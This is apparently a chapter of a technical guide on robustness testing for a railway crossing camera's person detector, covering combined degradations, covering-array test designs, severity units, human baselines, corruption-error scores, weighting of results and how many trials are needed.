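Conditions often occur together, and a system that withstands each one alone may fail when they combine. Suppose a detector needs a person to differ from the background by at least twice the noise. The person's coat differs from the background by 40 levels, and the noise in good light is 4 levels, so the ratio is 10. Fog that cuts the difference to 12 levels leaves a ratio of 3, and darkness that raises the noise to 10 levels leaves a ratio of 4. The detector finds the person in either case but misses them in fog at night, when the ratio is 1.2.

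Hefny and colleagues measured such a combination on a driving sequence of 200 frames. The table shows how much the error in the estimated path grew, compared with the clean video, with rain of 200 mm per hour, with 150 spots of dirt on the lens, and with both.

| SLAM system | Rain | Dirt | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | +31% | +1% | +32% | +45% |
| S3PO-GS | +23% | +33% | +56% | +243% |
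| GigaSLAM | +189% | +2% | +191% | +283% |

The combined effect exceeds the sum for all three systems. The figures are averages of three runs on one sequence, and for ORB-SLAM3 the difference is small in absolute terms, since its error grew from 13 to 19 cm. Other pairs behaved differently. On an indoor sequence, a cracked lens alone raised ORB-SLAM3's error by 1,564 percent and dirt alone raised it by 484 percent, but the two together raised it by 1,620 percent, only slightly more than the crack alone.

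Adding the miss rates under two changes is a poor way to predict the miss rate under both, because the sum can exceed 100 percent. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) multiplies accuracies instead. If a model is right on 90 percent of images under one change and 80 percent under another, and the changes act independently, it should be right on 72 percent under both. Accuracy well below 72 percent shows that the changes reinforce each other. Since the model makes some errors even on clean images, the railway should first divide each accuracy by the accuracy on clean images to avoid counting those errors twice.

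Arif and colleagues use this structure to run fewer tests. They run every test with one or two changes, then train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the results for three and four changes. On four image tasks and one language task, the method's overall error was below 7 percent, and it needed 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs. The largest error, about 11 percentage points, occurred where all three changes were strong. The method can also be wrong when three conditions interact in a way that does not appear in any pair.

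### The order of the effects

The order in which a program applies effects changes the picture. For example, suppose it adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels and a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of the 25 pixels around it. If the noise comes first, the blur reduces its standard deviation to 20/√25 = 4 levels, but if the blur comes first, the noise stays at 20. Edges are equally soft in both pictures.

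Both orders occur in a camera, because the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, and noise reduction then smooths the picture. The tester should apply the effects in the order of the imaging chain, from the light on the scene to the final compression. Becker and colleagues' scheme does not cover combined degradations, but its four stages follow the same order. *CoRE-UIR* (2026), which restores damaged aerial and satellite images, also applies its paired effects one after another instead of mixing two degraded pictures, because degradations accumulate this way in practice.

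Randomizing the order of degradations is useful in training. *Blind Ultrasound Image Enhancement via Self-Supervised Physics-Guided Degradation Modeling* (2026) applies blur before noise in some training images and after it in others, so that the network does not adapt to a single order. In testing, allowing every order mainly adds work. For three changes at six levels each, including zero, Arif and colleagues count 216 combinations if order does not matter and 916 if it does.

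Training on single effects does not necessarily prepare a model for combinations. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained networks on six corruptions separately and tested them on 160 ordered combinations. Training a network to represent an image the same way under every corruption helped only marginally. A network with a separate module to undo each corruption did consistently better, but the researchers switched on the modules for the corruptions they knew were present. A system running on a crossing camera would first have to identify which corruptions were present.

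The clean image has already been through a lens, a sensor and a processor, so sensor noise added to it comes after the processing that would normally alter it. Pixel values in an ordinary image file are also not proportional to light, which distorts simulated fog and darkness. The railway should record raw sensor values for its clean images if the camera allows it. *Dirty Pixels* (2017) used a calibrated simulation of the lens blur and low-light noise of a Nexus 5 phone. A leading image classifier of the time scored almost 60 percent worse on images simulated for the blurriest part of the lens in the dimmest light than on the original images.

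A single named condition may combine several changes. The low-light effect in *AegisBench* darkens the image, adds noise and tints it blue, and it reduced the share of people detected to zero. The paper does not establish which component was responsible. A tester can find out by switching off one component at a time while keeping the average brightness fixed.

### Choosing which combinations to run

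Suppose the railway tests five factors at four levels each: light on the track, fog, rain, dirt on the window and the data rate of the video. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or 512,000 images at 500 per combination. Distance need not be a sixth factor, because every run can include people at several distances.

A smaller set can still contain every pair of levels. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are 160 pairs of levels to cover. Each run contains 10 of them, so at least 16 runs are needed, and the following 16 are enough.

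| Run | Light (lux) | Fog visibility | Rain (mm/h) | Window covered | Data rate (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | No fog | 0 | 0% | 8 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 m | 3 | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100 m | 10 | 10% | 4 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 50 m | 50 | 2% | 2 |
| 5 | 100 | No fog | 3 | 2% | 4 |
| 6 | 100 | 200 m | 0 | 10% | 2 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 m | 50 | 5% | 8 |
| 8 | 100 | 50 m | 10 | 0% | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | No fog | 10 | 5% | 2 |
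| 10 | 10 | 200 m | 50 | 0% | 4 |
| 11 | 10 | 100 m | 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 50 m | 3 | 10% | 8 |
| 13 | 1 | No fog | 50 | 10% | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 200 m | 10 | 2% | 8 |
| 15 | 1 | 100 m | 3 | 0% | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 50 m | 0 | 5% | 4 |

Mathematicians call such a table a covering array, and *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) notes that NIST maintains an online database of them. Testers can look up arrays for other numbers of factors and levels there.

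The design is efficient because each pair appears in this table exactly once, but losing any run leaves some pairs untested. If the weather records show that 50 m fog never coincides with rain of 50 mm per hour, deleting run 4, which combines them, would also remove nine other pairs, including the only test of 50 m fog in daylight. The tester should replace run 4 with two or more runs that cover those nine pairs. A level that makes the detector fail by itself also leaves pairs untested, so it belongs in a separate test. If the detector finds nobody at 1 lux, for example, the tester learns nothing about the other four factors from runs 13 to 16, and a quarter of the pairs among those factors go untested.

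The design also depends on where the levels lie. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that combinatorial testing has to divide a continuous quantity such as visibility into steps. A failure may begin between two steps. In Hefny and colleagues' tests of fog at night, ORB-SLAM3's path error rose from 0.3 m to 28 m when visibility fell from 24 m to 21 m. Their program found this boundary in 8 trials instead of 37 by repeatedly halving the interval between a visibility at which the software worked and one at which it failed.

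The 16 runs cover pairs of levels, but they contain only 160 of the five factors' 640 possible combinations of three levels. Covering all 640 takes 64 runs. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) therefore recommends covering arrays as a supplement to other methods, such as random sampling.

Even for testing pairs of conditions, a covering array may find fewer failures than another test set of the same size. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer written questions about images. It combined five kinds of image damage with five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, 26 to 29 percent failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6 percent of all the combined tests failed.

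With 25 tests per question, pairwise arrays found 53 to 57 percent of these vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest levels found 65 to 68 percent, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80 percent. The arrays treated the kind and the strength of each change as separate factors, so they left out most exact pairings of image damage and typing error. The crossing's table does not have this handicap, but the result still suggests adding the strongest plausible combinations to the 16 runs, along with any that made an earlier detector fail.

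The 16 runs also cannot show which condition caused a failure, since 15 of them combine several. Arif and colleagues' approach would, because it tests conditions one at a time and in pairs. For the crossing it takes 106 runs: one clean, 15 with a single degraded factor and 90 with two. A railway that can do only the 16 runs should at least rerun each failed combination with one factor at a time returned to its clean level.

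Some combinations are worth testing even if the design omits them. On a stormy night, with 10 lux of light on the track and rain falling at 50 mm per hour, a passing lorry could throw mud over a tenth of the camera window. None of the 16 runs combines these three conditions.

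## Setting severity levels that can be compared

The severity levels in the 16 runs for the crossing are in units such as metres of visibility, but many published test sets only number their levels from 1 to 5. Each number stands for whatever settings a programmer chose, so level 3 of one effect may barely change an image while level 3 of another ruins it.

### Measuring how much an image has changed

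Three common measures compare a degraded image with its clean original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the differences between pixel values. For values from 0 to 255 it is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between matching pixels. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower figure means a stronger change. An error of 10 grey levels at every pixel gives an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 dB. Doubling the error lowers the PSNR by 6 dB.

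The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small areas, and identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a stronger change.

All three measures can be misleading. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) notes that PSNR often disagrees with human judgement, especially when the damage is uneven across the image. According to *A unified Benchmark for Multi-Frame Image Restoration under Severe Refractive Warping* (2026), PSNR and SSIM give misleading scores to blurry or slightly shifted images, while measures like LPIPS can miss fine structural errors. Uneven damage matters most at the crossing,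 where a person 80 m away covers about 224 of the frame's 2 million pixels. If an effect replaced that person with background 40 levels brighter and changed nothing else, the PSNR would be 56 dB, which normally indicates an almost perfect copy.

Becker and colleagues took these measurements for 59 effects at all five levels, using photographs from COCO, a standard data set for object detection. The table shows some of the results. The second blur comes from a set of distortions made for image-quality research, and the other effects come from ImageNet-C. A PSNR of 50 dB means that the effect left the image unchanged.

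| Effect | PSNR at level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | LPIPS at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian blur (ImageNet-C) | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian blur (image quality) | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 0.51 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 0.31 |
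| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 0.21 |

At level 3, noise has roughly 12 times the mean squared error of JPEG compression, and even the strongest compression changes the image less than the weakest noise. Elastic distortion is milder at level 3 than at level 1, so its levels are not in order of severity. The ranking also depends on the measure, since fog is a stronger change than noise under PSNR but a weaker one under LPIPS.

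The SSIM figures need more caution because the software probably calculated SSIM differently for the two sets. ImageNet-C's blur at level 1 and the image-quality blur at level 3 have nearly the same PSNR and LPIPS, but the image-quality blur is more than 20 times as far from a perfect SSIM score.

Measuring every level can also reveal faults in the test software. In the image-quality set, four of the 24 effects produced no change at any level on any of the three measures. The set's JPEG compression had a PSNR of 0.5 dB at level 5, which means a typical error of about 240 grey levels out of 255. Ordinary compression does not produce errors that large.

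### What COCO-Degradation found

Becker and colleagues built their detection benchmark, COCO-Degradation, from the same 59 effects. Nineteen are ImageNet-C's corruptions, including the four extra ones, 24 come from image-quality research, and 16 imitate faults in real cameras and their electronics. The benchmark applies one effect at a time to all 5,000 COCO validation images, at the levels the original programmers set, which makes 295 degraded copies of the set. The researchers mainly tested YOLOv10-m and repeated the tests on two other YOLO models and RT-DETR.

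Effects at the same severity level reduced accuracy by very different amounts. ImageNet-C's effects generally reduced it more than the image-quality effects did at the same level, which Becker and colleagues attribute to the different purposes of the two sets. ImageNet-C's designers wanted to stress models, while the image-quality set covers differences that people can see and that may leave objects intact. Effects that changed nothing may also explain part of the gap. The simulated camera faults sometimes caused abrupt failures that the other two groups did not represent well.

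Becker and colleagues keep the original levels and publish the measurements beside them. They advise testers to name the software, its level settings and the distortion measures in every report, so readers can tell which "level 3" a result refers to.

### Distortion is not harm

Levels with equal PSNR are not necessarily equally severe, as adversarial attacks show. If an attack changes no pixel by more than 8 grey levels, the MSE is at most 64 and the PSNR at least 30.1 dB. Of the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, only spatter has a PSNR above 30.1 dB at level 1. People often cannot see an attack this small, but it can reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy from about 95 percent to zero.

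Changing each pixel value in an 8-bit image by at most 4 levels guarantees a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that changes within this limit cut the accuracy of one specially trained ImageNet model from 79.1 to 53.1 percent.

Models can also tolerate very large changes. *Perceptual Video Coding for Machines via Satisfied Machine Ratio Modeling* (2022) describes an experiment in which classifiers tolerated images with an average PSNR of only 9.56 dB. Another model had predicted how much each pixel could change, so the distortion fell where it mattered least. The classifiers were old, but the result shows that the position and pattern of a change can matter more than its size.

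Real photographs of fog or darkness usually have no clean original to compare with. Some programs score the quality of a single image without one, but Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics*, found that four such scores barely predicted whether three classifiers would be right on ImageNet-C images. The area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The railway therefore cannot estimate its miss rate by running a quality score over stored frames.

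### Physical units

A severity level in metres or lux means the same thing in every test set, and the railway can compare it with conditions on site. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, converted ImageNet-C's five fog levels into equivalent visibilities of 55 to 110 m. They then tested five small models that answer questions about images, asking them to name an object in a marked box in 1,000 COCO scenes at visibilities from 250 m down to about 2 m.

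In fog, accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of its clean value at all five ImageNet-C levels. It fell halfway from its clean value to chance only at 12 to 16 m. A tester who used the ImageNet-C levels alone would have concluded that fog hardly matters, because none of them came near the point of failure.

Those distances do not carry over to the crossing, because fog removes more contrast the farther light travels through it, and the typical scene was only 14 m deep. If visibility is defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent, a person 80 m from the crossing camera would lose as much contrast at a visibility of about 60 m as an object 14 m away would at about 10 m. The marked objects also filled at least 3 percent of the image, while that person fills about 0.01 percent. The crossing's detector will probably fail in much thinner fog.

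Units also help readers notice when studies disagree. In *AegisBench*, three detectors found nobody after losing 4.47 stops of light, but Feng and Zhou's detector kept 36 percent of its precision after losing six. This may be partly because Feng and Zhou simulated an automatic gain that brightened the picture, whereas the AegisBench images became darker at each level. Studies should therefore report the camera's exposure and gain along with the light level.

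A severity level given in a unit does not fully describe a condition. *AegisBench* simulated grey smoke and coarse-grained brown dust that were almost equally dense and left almost the same overall contrast. At the strongest level, one detector found 39 percent of people in the smoke but only 6 percent in the dust.

The severity of blur also depends on the size of the target. *AegisBench* scales motion blur to the width of the picture, so the same level smears the image by 100 pixels in one data set and 16 in the other, although most people in both cover a similar number of pixels. For the crossing, it is better to give both the blur length and the person's width in pixels.

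Physical units suit severity levels for weather, light and motion because people can measure these conditions on site. For example, *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) describes road-weather stations that report visibility in metres. A faulty white balance has no physical unit that applies outside the camera.

### Human performance as the yardstick

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* sets the range of a test by how much an image can change without affecting people's answers. Within that range, the software's answers should not change either. The method measures visual change on a scale from 0 to 1, as one minus the visual information fidelity score, which estimates how much of the original's visible information survives.

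About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they contained a car. The researchers sorted the images by visual change and looked for the point where people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. People tolerated a visual change of 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.48 for random colour changes. The requirement allows no loss of accuracy, and none of 13 classifiers met it with 95 percent confidence. ResNet50 missed it by less than half a percentage point under noise, so a railway would also need to know how far each classifier fell short.

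Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants. For the nine corruptions they checked, ImageNet-C's five levels cover between 33 and 59 percent of the scale. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise leaves out almost everything below 0.5, so two models with nearly the same score on ImageNet-C scored differently once the test included milder noise.

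They also score a model against people. They plot accuracy against visual change for both and find the fraction of the area under the human curve that lies above the model's curve. The score is 1 minus that fraction, so a model that equals or beats people at every level of change scores 1. For frost, a standard ResNet50 scored 0.52, which rose to 0.69 after further training on images from the full range.

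This measure suits effects without a physical unit, and jobs that a person would otherwise do, such as a signaller watching the crossing on a screen. It also keeps unrecognisable images out of the test. *SwordBench* (2026) dropped ImageNet-C's level 5 because the damage often hides the object.

The limits depend on the people, the images and the task. For frost, the tolerated change was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. The scale cannot handle effects that move parts of the image. Showing images for only 200 milliseconds also understates what people could see with more time. In *LAION-C* (2025), the best model far outperformed the best human on three kinds of distortion, including stickers, so testing only the range that people tolerate would be too lenient for those distortions.

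### The strength at which the system fails

The tester can also set a minimum accuracy and increase the degradation until the system falls below it. Testers can find this failure threshold without agreeing on what "severe" means.

A test at one or two fog strengths can miss the point at which a detector fails. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added fog of ten strengths to videos of drones. A detector trained on clear images lost 96 percent of its average precision between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in the lighter half of the range. Training on foggy images moved the point of failure to thicker fog but lowered accuracy in clear air by 9.1 percent. The program that added the fog made it thickest at the centre of the picture instead of using real distances, so the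 point of failure cannot be converted to metres.

Testers have to set the pass mark before they see the results, or they may be tempted to choose one that the system meets. *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026) required compressed radar data to keep 90 percent of the original detections and to add false ones amounting to no more than 10 percent of the original number. It fixed both figures before anyone read the results, then looked for the lowest data rate that passed.

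The halving search that Hefny and colleagues used for fog can find the threshold only if a stronger effect always does more harm, so it would not work for elastic distortion. In *CrowdCC*, the average error rose with strength for all 23 corruptions, but not necessarily for every image or model, so each trial should use the average error over many images.

With attacks, the measured threshold is only an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change.

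A failure threshold is useful for deciding when to rely on a particular system. It is less useful for comparing detectors with different pass marks, and finding it requires more test runs than testing at a fixed set of levels.

### Levels for the crossing camera

The 16 combined runs use a few widely spaced levels. Tests of a single condition need closer steps, and each step should remove a similar share of what the detector needs. Equal steps in metres of visibility would not do this. If visibility is defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent, reducing it from 200 to 150 m cuts the remaining contrast of a person at 80 m from 30 to 20 percent, while reducing it from 100 to 50 m cuts that contrast from 9 percent to under 1 percent.

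| Condition | Levels | Effect of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 350, 170, 115 and 85 m visibility | Contrast at 80 m falls to about 50, 25, 12 and 6 percent |
| Night | 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 lux at a 33 ms exposure | Signal-to-noise ratio falls from 10 to about 7, 4 and 2 |
| Motion | 5, 10, 20 and 33 ms exposure | A cyclist 40 m away, about 10 pixels wide, smears over 1, 3, 5 and 9 pixels |
| Rain | 3, 10 and 50 mm per hour | From drizzle to the heaviest rain in local records |
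| Compression | 8, 4, 2 and 1 Mbit/s | Each step halves the data |
| Faulty processing, such as a wrong black level | Several strengths up to the human limit | Volunteers still find as many people as in clean frames |

As in the tests of viewing angle, the volunteers for the last row should have plenty of time.

Suppose the railway decides beforehand that the software may miss at most 5 percent of people on the track. The software misses 3 percent at a visibility of 170 m and 12 percent at 115 m, so it crosses the limit somewhere between them. In further trials, it misses 6 percent at 140 m and 4 percent at 155 m. The railway should use 155 m as its threshold, since that is the lowest visibility tested at which the software met the limit. If local records show visibility below 155 m for 40 hours a year, the railway needs another way to check the track during those hours.

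## Scoring the results

A full evaluation of the crossing camera produces dozens of miss rates, one for each condition and severity level. Someone choosing between two detectors may want to combine these rates into one number, but which detector scores better can depend on how the rates are combined.

### Corruption Error, relative error and flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the standard scores for software that names the object in a picture. They start from E(s,c), the share of images a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity level s. Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, got 92 percent of images wrong under impulse noise, averaged over the five levels, but only 57 percent under changes in brightness. To make corruptions comparable, they divide a model's errors by AlexNet's, which gives the Corruption Error (CE):

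CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) of the model / Σₛ E(s,c) of AlexNet

The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values in ImageNet-C, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] of the model / Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] of AlexNet

Its average over the corruptions is the relative mCE, which measures how much accuracy a model loses, whatever its starting accuracy. The two scores can disagree. The example below uses two corruptions, with errors already averaged over the severity levels and an invented reference model in place of AlexNet.

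| Model | Clean error | Error in noise | Error in fog | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 90% | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 10% | 63% | 56% | 70 | 110.5 |
| Model B | 30% | 72% | 64% | 80 | 84.5 |

Model A's CE is 63/90 = 0.70 in noise and 56/80 = 0.70 in fog. Its relative CE is (63 − 10)/(90 − 40) = 1.06 in noise and (56 − 10)/(80 − 40) = 1.15 in fog. Model A has the better mCE, and Model B has the better relative mCE. A railway should prefer Model A, which makes fewer errors in every condition. The relative score helps a researcher tell whether a new model resists corruption better or is just more accurate in general. It should never be used alone, because the error of a model that is wrong on every clean image cannot rise under corruption, so a model that is wrong on every image, clean or corrupted, scores a perfect 0.

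The original 2019 results show the same split. ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. Its clean error was 23.9 percent, compared with AlexNet's 43.5 percent, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the gain on corrupted images came from this general improvement. Some other designs of the time did better on both scores, including ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

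Dividing by a reference model's error also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's error rose by 13 percentage points under changes in brightness and by 49 under impulse noise. One extra point of error therefore adds 7.7 points to a model's relative CE for brightness, but 2 points for impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network, had a relative CE of 229 on JPEG compression, and that one score raised its relative mCE from about 110 to 118.

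Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline can be used. *CrowdCC* uses CSRNet, a crowd-counting model, and also reports each model's loss as a percentage of its own clean error. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) points out that a score based only on the model's own clean error can miss a general decline. Suppose a software update raises the crossing detector's miss rate from 2 to 4 percent on clean images and from 10 to 20 percent in fog. The loss relative to clean error is 400 percent both before and after the update, but a comparison with a fixed reference shows that the errors have doubled. The railway can use its current detector as the reference.

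The flip rate measures stability instead of accuracy. Testers change an image in small steps, for instance by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time, and count how often the model's answer changes from one frame to the next. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is

FP = (number of frames whose answer differs from that of the frame before) / (m × (n − 1))

Noise frames have no natural order, so each one is compared with the clean image instead of the previous frame. The flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) averages it over ten kinds of change. While a picture gradually changed size, ResNet-18 switched its answer in 15.6 percent of steps and AlexNet in 23.5 percent, a flip rate of 66 percent. The flip rate is calculated without the correct answers, so a detector that never reports anybody gets a perfect 0. At the crossing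 it is still useful alongside the miss rate, because a detection that comes and goes can delay an alarm.

### What averages hide

Suppose the railway tests 16 conditions, and the detector misses 1 percent of people in 15 of them and 40 percent in the other. The average is (15 × 1 + 40)/16 = 3.4 percent, which is within the railway's limit of 5 percent despite the 40 percent miss rate in one condition.

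*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) shows a similar pattern in models that answer questions about pictures, which it tested under 133 kinds and strengths of image change. On one of its two question sets, Qwen3-VL-30B had the smallest average loss of nine models, but its largest single loss was 29.4 percentage points, compared with 26.3 for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. For each of these two models, only five of the 133 changes lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean value, so the average mostly reflected harmless changes. With 869 questions per setting, the three-point difference between their largest losses could partly be chance.

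The table compares four ways to summarise results. Its figures assume that the bad condition in the crossing example occurs 0.5 percent of the time.

| Score | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 3.4% | Which of two detectors copes better with the list as a whole? |
| Worst condition | 40% | Does the detector stay within the limit in every tested condition? |
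| Average weighted by frequency | 1.2% | What share of people will the detector miss in service? |
| Attack success rate | Needs a separate test | How often does someone who uses a given method get past the detector? |

Reliability engineers often use the weighted average. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the possible inputs into small cells, multiply each cell's failure rate by how often inputs from that cell occur, and add up the results. They warn that a test set seldom has the same mix as real use, because developers usually collect balanced data. *The missing link* (2021) applies the same sum to automated driving and suggests taking the conditions from CV-HAZOP. The conditions must not overlap, so the sum needs terms such as "fog by day", "fog by night", "clear day" and "clear night" rather than separate terms for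 "fog" and "night".

The weights should reflect how often people are on the track in each condition, not how many hours it lasts. If trespassers prefer the bad condition and 5 percent of foot crossings happen in it, the weighted miss rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95 percent, more than twice the figure based on hours.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate failure estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. On a person detector for road scenes, this method revealed weaknesses in particular situations and gaps in the data that a single pooled rate had hidden. Each estimate has an uncertainty of W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a pass-or-fail result. A situation with 8 observations has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with 500 has 0.004, so readers can see which estimates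 rest on few observations.

The weighted average cannot exceed the value for the worst condition. Patel and Jung (2026) use this fact in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* to show that a system that meets a limit in every condition also meets it under any mix of weather, as long as each condition in service resembles the one recorded. The worst condition is therefore the safer basis for a pass mark when nobody knows how often each condition occurs.

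Attackers choose their conditions, so attacks need a separate figure. An attack's success rate depends on how testers count. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 people, and a printed pattern hides 40 of those 80. The attack succeeded against 50 percent of the people the detector could find, but the miss rate with the pattern is 60 percent. The rate also depends on the number of attempts, since a method that works 10 percent of the time works at least once in ten independent attempts 65 percent of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are "apples-to-oranges". Their main example is attacks on language models, but the same counting problems arise in computer vision. Whatever the counting method, a weak attack gives a rate that is too low.

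### Corruptions that measure the same weakness

An average can also count one weakness several times if the corruptions overlap. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) say that two corruptions overlap when models' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. To measure overlap, they train one copy of a network on clean images only, a second on images that include the first corruption, and a third on images that include the second corruption. For each copy they calculate R, its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Then, for each corruption, they divide the gain in R from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the corruption itself. The overlap score is the average of these two fractions, and negative results count as 0.

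For example, suppose the copies have these values of R.

| Copy trained on | Gaussian noise | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Shot noise | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Training on Gaussian noise improves R under shot noise by 0.36, compared with 0.40 from training on shot noise itself. The gains are the same in the other direction, so the overlap score is 0.9, and a benchmark that contains both noises counts nearly the same ability twice.

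In ImageNet-C, the three noises, four blurs and pixelation overlap most with the other corruptions, and they make up eight of the 15 types. Laugros and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four versions known to do well on ImageNet-C. The four versions lowered the average CE by 10 to 22 points on those eight corruptions, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven. A developer who tries to lower the mCE is therefore likely to get a model that handles blur better than changes in light.

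Two further corruptions, one that painted over the border of the image and one that covered a random square, did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. Three of the four improved models did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both. So a good mCE is not evidence that a detector can find someone partly hidden by the equipment cabinet.

In a companion paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same researchers sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by overlap. Across 21 models, the average correlation between the accuracy losses from two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 between categories. Benchmarks that covered more categories were also better at predicting results on real photographs. The correlation with accuracy losses on ObjectNet, the set of household objects in odd positions, was 0.695 for six corruptions from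 two categories and 0.757 for one corruption from each of the six categories.

A simple remedy is to average within each category first and then across categories. If a detector misses 30 percent of people under Gaussian noise, 30 percent under shot noise and 10 percent in fog, the plain average is 23 percent and the average by category is 20 percent. Laugros and colleagues needed two weeks on one graphics processor to compute overlap scores for all of ImageNet-C, because they had to train thirty networks. The railway could instead run several existing detectors and check whether those that degrade most under one condition also degrade most under the other. Two overlapping conditions can both stay in the test, because the worst-condition score does not count anything twice.

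### How many trials are enough

A detector that misses nobody in a test may still miss people in service. If its true miss rate is α, it gets through n independent trials without a miss with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below α, this probability must be at most 5 percent, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α), or roughly 3/α

For a limit of 1 percent, 299 trials without a miss are enough to show that the miss rate is probably below the limit. For the railway's limit of 5 percent, 59 are enough. Each miss raises the number of trials needed. With one miss, the railway would need 473 trials for the 1 percent limit and 93 for the 5 percent limit.

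The formula assumes independent trials, but neighbouring video frames are not independent. The Caltech pedestrian data, described in *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015), have about 250,000 labelled frames but only 2,300 different people, each visible for about 5 seconds. The standard test uses one frame in 30 to reduce the repetition, which at 30 frames a second still leaves about five pictures of each person.

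How long image quality stays correlated between frames depends on the scene. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026) measured quality frame by frame in reconstructed video and found that the correlation lasted about 6 frames in one clip and 47 in a slower one. As a result, 300 frames of the slower clip are equivalent to only about six independent ones.

Statisticians can allow for this by treating each video as the unit of analysis. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a test of models that predict how a video continues, ran 27,000 trials on clips from 704 videos. Resampling whole videos instead of single trials made the confidence intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent trials, the 27,000 trials gave about as much precision as 6,000 independent ones for the most affected score.

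Counting each recording as a trial, instead of each frame, can remove nearly all the evidence. Patel and Jung tested whether a limit on false detections by a LiDAR (laser scanner) detector that held in one condition also held in another, such as rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a clear yes or no when they counted frames, but only 5 did when they counted recordings. One of their two data sets, nuScenes, has 150 test recordings, about half the 299 that a 1 percent limit requires.

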